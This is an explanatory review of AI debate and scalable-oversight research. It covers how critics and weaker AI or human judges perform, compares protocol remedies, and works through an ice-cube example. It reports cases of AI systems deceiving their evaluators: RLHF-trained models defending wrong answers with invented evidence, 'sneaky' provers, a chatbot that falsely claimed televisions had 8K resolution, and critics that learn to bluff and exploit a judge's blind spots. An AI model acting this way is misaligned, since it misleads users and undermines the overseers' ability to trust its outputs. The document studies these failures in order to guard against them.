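Critics can be more useful to a judge when they haven't been trained to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic chooses whether to agree with a proposed answer, and a weaker AI judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The study covers programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

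| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer defended by its author | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
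| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate improved on a one-sided defence in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the five was the gpt-oss models on mathematics, where the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so debate mainly avoided the harm done by the one-sided defence.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the programming and logic cases where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

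Some weaker judges checked answers less often when they had a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached correct verdicts on programming, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it often summarised the critic's opinion instead. Sah and colleagues found something similar in people, who were less likely to pay for feedback on an adviser who sounded sure.

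A single critique produced all of the improvement. Where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals that followed in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a reply, but it faced a critic that had learned to bluff, and a reply has less to correct when the critic is trying to give its honest opinion.

Even the stronger judges may have depended on that honesty. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges adopting the critic's verdict. With the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it recognised the right verdict) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this drop. But if a judge mostly copies the critic, training the critic to win could remove the benefit. If the critic always objects, the judge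 can't use the objection itself to tell whether an answer is wrong, and would have to rely on the critic's reasons.

Weak judges can also accept wrong answers when both sides argue well. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments with smaller models in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one set of programming tasks where two debaters each proposed a solution, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no arguments and 90% of the time after a debate. It seems to have assumed that one of two confident debaters had to be right. The arguments made wrong explanations look better, which is the opposite of a critic talking the judge out of a correct one.

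The same experiments tested a very mild form of optimisation: the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored best. On logic puzzles with one proposed answer, this raised the accuracy of the larger models' judge from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming, it helped consultancy slightly more than debate. Mild optimisation can therefore make a judge more accurate, even though much heavier optimisation can teach a critic to exploit the judge.

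### What training does to human judges

The best-known evidence from human evaluators comes from training a model to defend its own answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and the argument for it, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

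| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluator laziness is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and ran slightly more tests on them. The trained model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and its wrong programs were harder to read.

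The faults in this experiment, such as the stories that the reward model never saw, make it a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. ICLR Blogposts adds that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. In a rerun that restored the missing-story faults but kept a newer model and better prompts, the reward hacking did not return, so the result may depend on details of the original setup. ICLR Blogposts also reports that the original team regards the flawed rewards as a deliberate part of the design.

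But these faults concern how the model came to write misleading answers. People still approved wrong answers more often after training, which is good evidence that optimised arguments can fool people who are trying to be accurate. The misleading text in this study was an explanation, and nobody argued against it.

It is unknown whether a trained critic would fool people just as well. The critics that beat Kenton and colleagues' judge by writing at length might do worse with people, who mostly preferred the shorter answer when they could compare it with a padded version. A critic trained on human verdicts would adapt to human weaknesses instead, and the research on confidence suggests that one of these might be trust in confident claims. Its critiques could then become short and confident, like the ice cube dismissal, if that worked better than writing at length.

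Training a critic directly on human verdicts would take thousands of hours of judging. A run the size of Wells and colleagues' has 100 steps of 512 debates each, or 51,200 debates, which would take more than 8,500 hours to judge at ten minutes per verdict. Developers are therefore likely to use AI judges or reward models, and the critic will learn to exploit their mistakes, only some of which people also make. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to judge the next generation during training, while people design the rules and audit the results. In that case, experiments with AI judges are directly relevant to training, and experiments with people are more relevant to the audits.

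Testing trained critics on people would cost far less than training them on people. Researchers could take critiques of the same solutions from the beginning and end of a training run, as the RLHF study did with answers, and show each person one version. If people rejected correct solutions more often after reading the later critiques, the critic would have learned to mislead people as well as its AI judge. Comparing runs with and without a word limit would show whether the limit also protects human judges.

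## Oversight protocols that could correct the imbalance

A word limit on critiques restored some balance in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, but a critic can bluff as easily in a short critique as in a long one. Other remedies change what each side has to write, how the judge reads it, or when the judge decides. Researchers have argued for most of these remedies more than they have tested them.

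A good remedy has to do more than make critics lose. A judge who distrusts every rebuttal will accept more correct explanations, but also more wrong ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a score for how far a protocol favours the truth:

score = ln P(judge believes an agent arguing for the true answer) − ln P(judge believes an agent arguing for the false answer)

If a judge believes truthful agents 80% of the time and lying ones 60% of the time, the score is 0.29. If the judge becomes more trusting and the figures rise to 95% and 75%, truthful agents win more often but the score falls to 0.24. The score is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, for a judge who sides with the ice cube dismissal 60% of the time.

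### Making both sides build a case

An explainer has to get every step right, while a critic who only attacks has nothing to defend. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020, each debater states an answer, builds a case for it and attacks the other's case. A critic who calls the ice cube explanation wrong must also claim that the level drops and say why, which gives the explainer something to attack.

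The debaters also write at the same time, so neither can adapt an opening case to the other's. Findings conflict on who benefits when debaters take turns. Judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates tended to side with whoever spoke first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided turn-taking because the same team's earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker. Having debaters write simultaneously and showing their cases in both orders protects against either advantage.

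Barnes and colleagues did not compare equal roles with unequal ones, so nobody knows how much the rule helps. The rule gives the judge two cases to read, and it can exclude a useful critic. A referee who finds a gap in a proof often doesn't know whether the theorem is true, and shouldn't have to argue that it is false. Equal roles suit questions with a few possible answers, such as whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises.

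### One disputed claim at a time

Under the same rules, each new round concerns a single disputed claim from the round before. This is called recursion, and it works as follows:

1. Each debater writes an answer and two to four claims that support it, in at most 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's case, again in at most 250 characters altogether.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own case.
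4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose the objection in step 4 because a protocol that works even then is safer to rely on.

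Recursion requires less of the judge's attention, because each round holds at most 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) and the judge mostly needs the last round. Recursion also makes evasion harder. In the free-text debates, a dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question and hope that the judge lost track of it. In a recursive debate, they have to either concede the objection or let it decide the debate.

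However, the rules also reward petty objections. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. An honest debater who is ahead may then concede a small point rather than risk losing the debate over it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but were fairly sure that this wasn't quite the right inference.

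### Questioning an earlier copy

Recursive debate made vagueness a bigger problem, because a claim loses its context when the debaters argue about it separately. Cross-examination is meant to fix this. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent wrote the disputed claim. The copy answers in up to 200 characters without knowing what was said later in the debate. The debater can do this privately roughly ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

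In one of Barnes and colleagues' examples, a dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and later claims that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of the dishonest debater which range it meant, then attacks the addition if 5 is included or the claim if it isn't. If the copies give different answers, there is a written record of the contradiction.

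In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The honest debater can ask copies of its opponent about one detail of such a solution at a time, and the copies must give consistent answers.

People can't be copied, so human debaters need a substitute for copies. In one version, a debater who gets a surprising answer can rewind the debate to the relevant round and replay it with the opponent committed to that answer. In another, each debater has a partner who waits outside. The opponent's partner reads the debate up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. If the questioner's partner can tell the two answers apart, the questioner's team wins. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the version with partners. A commenter suggested a stricter rule, under which a team loses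 if its two members answer differently. The commenter then noticed that a debater could exploit this rule by asking something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree.

The evidence for the whole rule set is thin. The free-text debates had clearly failed, and Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems promising in several practical examples". But they give no success rates and don't report reaching their target of 90% accuracy in ten minutes. Most of the testing took place inside the team, and Michael and colleagues describe earlier recursive debates of this kind as small-scale experiments on tricky questions. It is also unclear how AI systems trained under the rules would behave. A debater has to be unpredictable to an opponent who is a copy of itself while staying consistent with its own earlier copies, and Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable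 solution.

### Critics that must name the step

A simpler rule requires the critic to name the disputed step and give a reason the judge could test, because a bare dismissal gives the judge nothing to check. The rule forbids "That is wrong" but allows "Step 2 is wrong, because 90 g of meltwater fills only 80 cm³." The reason in the second example is false, but a judge with a measuring jug can test it and reject it.

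The best evidence for rebuttals that give concrete reasons comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critics that helped gave specific grounds for rejecting an answer, such as an input on which a program fails or a pattern that breaks a proposed rule. In the programming tasks, a second AI system arguing for an answer did not provide the same benefit, so the critic's benefit did not come just from adding text. But requiring such reasons works only if the judge checks them, which the weaker judges in that study often failed to do.

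AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, but they also report flaws that don't exist. These false alarms are their main drawback. When Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with an answer, most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critics for winning, and those critics objected to nearly everything. The number of false alarms therefore seems to depend heavily on what the critic gains by objecting.

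Even a fairly good critic can raise many false objections. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are correct, and that a critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. That makes 18 justified objections and 16 false ones. An evaluator who believes every objection rejects 16 correct explanations to catch 18 wrong ones. If the critic has to give checkable reasons, and the evaluator then recognizes 12 of the false objections but misses two real errors, the evaluator rejects only 4 correct explanations and still catches 16 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has yet measured how much requiring checkable reasons helps human evaluators.

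A critic can also follow the rule and still bluff, as critics did with Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Naming a step makes a bluff easier to expose, but someone still has to check the step.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to use a critic first test the critic's accuracy and the judge's habit of checking. Both tests matter more as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, although they are also better critics.

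### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also make the explanation easier to follow. In the earlier model of a 20-step explanation, raising an evaluator's chance of following each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of following them all.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a much smaller verifier model could check. A "helpful" version of the larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned to reject the sneaky solutions. As training went on, people under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

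The result for the helpful solutions is encouraging because it shows that writing for a weak AI checker can also help people. But the sneaky solutions are a concern, since a model that learns what makes a solution easy to accept can use that knowledge for wrong solutions too. Relatedly, Elasky and colleagues describe this method as training for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

Later work has given critics a larger role, which gives the explainer a reason to be right as well as clear. Requiring short numbered steps lowered accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' runs, so imposing a tidy format cannot replace learning what a checker can follow. Clearer explanations would probably also resist dismissals better, since fewer evaluators would get lost and have to take the critic's word for it, but this has not been tested.

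### Checklists, questions and more time

Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training among the remedies that others have proposed for biased judges. They did not test these, but their experiment shows that making people read carefully is not enough. Each participant completed a practice round with feedback, had to spend a minimum time on every speech and mark it as read, and could earn a bonus for a correct verdict. Liu and colleagues also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The remaining judges still identified the culprit only about half the time.

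Inattention is a problem in other debates, though. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of their human judges' wrong verdicts, sometimes finding several for one verdict. In debates, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25 cases, and had made an invalid leap of logic in two. In 26 cases, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes from the story. More time or a checklist might have prevented many of the 25 errors of reading, but could do little about evidence that doesn't fit into a quote. Khan and colleagues attributed most of the errors to poor performance by the honest debater, who often chose the wrong quotes.

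A checklist for dismissals might have evaluators identify which step the critic disputes and why, then check whether the reason is true and whether it would change the answer if it were. The last check is the useful one in the ice cube example, because the air does escape but that alone doesn't lower the water.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Judges could therefore accept anything both debaters agreed on, and had to rule against a debater who was clearly caught lying. Spotting one lie is usually easier than weighing two whole cases. However, the assumption is false when both debaters lie, and Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a model in training no credit for becoming somewhat more honest.

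Judges can also take a more active part. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could tell the debaters what they currently believed, ask questions and request specific evidence between turns. A judge who can ask "why would the level drop?" makes it harder for a critic to leave out the reason. The experiment had good results, but it is unclear how much the judges' participation contributed to them. In a preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues, letting an AI judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy.

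Some questions may be too hard for human judges whatever help they get. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to identify these questions, so that developers can avoid training on unreliable verdicts.

### Judging after the consequences

Confidence persuades people most when they never find out who was right. Delayed judgement addresses this by showing evaluators the consequences of an answer before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with chatbots that advise customers. In the main task, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it.

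Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. It learned to please customers with false claims. In one case, it said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. They trained another chatbot on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought met the requirement. This chatbot truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

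In both cases the evaluator was an AI model, which also simulated the outcomes. But 200 people then tried the finished chatbots, half using one and half using the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
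| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The benefit score is −1 for buying something that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged slightly below 0, which means its customers were slightly worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

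A simulated outcome helps even when it is imperfect, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A chatbot that exaggerates can raise the customer's hopes, but it can't make the simulated television more likely to have 8K resolution. If the simulator is wrong about something, the chatbot may learn the same mistake, but it gains nothing by misleading anyone about the outcome.

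In the ice cube example, delayed judgement means watching the glass while the ice melts, so it doesn't matter how confident the critic sounded. This remedy is much harder to apply to a proof, a legal opinion or a plan that takes ten years to succeed or fail. Simulating the outcome of a proof would require knowing whether it is correct. Liang and colleagues also accept that complex, multi-stage processes will need more than a simple simulation. Where outcomes are slow or expensive to check, developers could still check a random sample of disputes and use the results to learn which critics and judges deserve trust.

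### Juries

Recursive debate has a weakness that grows with the number of claims a dishonest debater can steer towards. Suppose a judge misjudges one in 100 final claims, and the debater can choose among 100 of them. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one claim will fool the judge. A skilled debater familiar with the judge will steer towards that claim.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* reports that they show systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that they argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the danger. In the example, three judges who vote and make independent mistakes would be wrong about three final claims in 10,000. The chance that the jury misjudges at least one of the 100 claims falls to 3%. If all three judges have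 the same blind spots, it stays at 63%. The idea that escaping air must lower the water may well be a blind spot that many people share.

Human juries have had modest success with voting and none with discussion. AI juries show how much shared mistakes can weaken a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so by the formula used earlier for people who judge the same texts, nine such judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones.

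Copies of one model can be even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a Qwen3 model on one test. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when the correlation is 0.95. Models from different companies also made correlated errors, at least when they all got the same prompt.

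Discussion may be more useful than voting when jurors are looking for errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of one AI model examined step-by-step reasoning, first separately and then together. The group did clearly better than any copy alone, mainly because it found more of the real errors. The share of its objections that were justified stayed about the same or fell slightly. Discussion lets a juror who spots a mistake show it to the others, who might otherwise outvote that juror.

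Discussion can also lead jurors to give in to a wrong majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member AI panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were different models playing different people. Panels of identical models went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Requiring panels of three identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Expanding a panel from three to seven members did not reliably improve accuracy in the same experiments.

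### How little the judge has to read

If the judge's attention is scarce, it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. Those bits can come from the question or from anything the debaters write, and the judge can use each one to decide where to look next.

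For a computation made up of simple operations,

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

The bound comes from a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the critic points to one operation in a written-out computation. They call it cross-examination too, although it involves no questions.

| Operations written out | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 million | 23 |
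| 1 billion | 33 |

If the answer depends on every one of n bits in the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For example, a judge who reads only three bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most seven different places in the debate. Letting the judge inspect random places doesn't help in the cases that matter most here.

These results favour a very short rebuttal if it points to a specific place. The critic only has to write "Operation 512,007", but the explainer has to write out the whole computation. The protocol therefore moves work from the judge to the debaters, which is worthwhile if the debaters are AI systems and the judge is a person.

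A human judge will need far more than 23 bits, which is about three letters of text. Each 250-character argument in the OpenAI rules takes up around 2,000 bits, and Barnes and colleagues found that even that was often too short to define a word precisely. A phrase like "the iceberg's displacement" lacks the fixed meaning of a computer's operations. Li and colleagues count the questions put to a person, which is closer to measuring human effort. They treat the person as a function that answers yes or no, and look for protocols that need few answers. Neither the bit count nor the question count includes the time it takes to understand a question.

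### The ice cube, round by round

The following worked example, a debate about the ice cube, combines four of these remedies: equal roles, recursion, cross-examination and the rule that critics must name a step. No one has tested the combination.

In the first round, the explainer and the critic write their cases at the same time. The explainer's takes about 200 characters:

> The level stays the same. (1) The floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, which is 90 g, or 90 cm³. (2) It melts into 90 g of water, which fills 90 cm³. (3) The bubble's air weighs almost nothing.

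The critic would like to write only that the explainer is wrong, but has to supply a case:

> The level drops. (1) The bubble takes up space below the surface. (2) The air escapes when the ice melts. (3) Nothing takes its place, so the water falls.

The dismissal has already lost some of its advantage because it now contains a false claim. For a bubble low in the cube, the critic's first two claims are true, but the third is wrong because meltwater from the ice above the surface replaces the air.

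Before objecting, the explainer cross-examines a copy of the critic by asking, "Just before melting, how many cm³ of the cube, ice and air together, are below the surface?" The explainer can use any answer in its objection.

| Critic's reply | What the explainer can attack |
|---|---|
| 90 cm³ | Claim 3, because 90 g of meltwater fills exactly 90 cm³ |
| 100 cm³ | The figure itself, because a floating cube of 90 g can't push aside 100 g of water |
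| No clear answer | Claim 3, which depends on how much space the cube took up |

Suppose the critic says 100 cm³, with 90 for the ice and 10 for the bubble. This is also the critic's best objection to the explanation. The rule about naming a step forces them to state the objection as "Claim 1 is wrong, because the cube pushes aside 100 cm³," which turns a dismissal into a claim that can be checked.

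The explainer challenges the objection, and the second round covers only that objection. The explainer argues that water pushes a floating object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. If the cube weighed 90 g and displaced 100 g of water, it would rise until it displaced only 90 g. The critic has to argue that a floating object can displace more than its own weight. A judge who remembers no physics can look up Archimedes' principle, or float the cube in a glass filled to the brim and weigh the water that spills out.

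The protocol gives the judge a question they can settle without having to work out what happens to the water level. Two full rounds and one question with its answer come to at most 2,400 characters, or about 400 words, which takes around two minutes to read. That is much longer than the original dispute, so the protocol doesn't save time on an argument this small.

A short rebuttal can still win if it is right. If the iron nail from earlier replaces the bubble and the explainer still says the water level stays the same, the critic can write, "Claim 2 leaves out the nail. It pushed aside 7.9 cm³ of water while afloat, but takes up 1 cm³ on the bottom." This rebuttal is about 100 characters long, identifies the faulty step, gives a reason, and can be checked with a kitchen scale and a measuring jug.

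### Two pipes

The protocol would not have settled another of the OpenAI physics debates. Beth Barnes, playing both sides, considered whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She believed it had to if there was no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water should squirt farther. The honest side was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

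Equal roles help a little here, because the honest side can present the argument about perpetual motion as its own case, and the judge might well find it more convincing. But the judge would then be comparing two large arguments, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary.

The other rules favour the dishonest side. The honest debater has to name a faulty step but can only guess which one it is, and a wrong guess sends the judge to a true claim. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater uses terms consistently and doesn't know where the mistake is either. Extra time or a jury wouldn't help, because closer scrutiny would only confirm that the claim is true.

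Barnes and colleagues describe a counting version in which both debaters know the total for a very large range, perhaps from a formula, but can count exactly only within small blocks. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess over eight of 1,024 blocks. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong, but each time the range is halved, both halves look about right, so the debater has to choose one at random. After ten halvings, the debater reaches one of the eight false counts less than 1% of the time.

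Prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, lets the critic win without finding the error, but only against arguments that don't depend entirely on any single claim. In the pipe example, someone could settle the question by turning on the water and measuring, as long as friction didn't obscure the answer.
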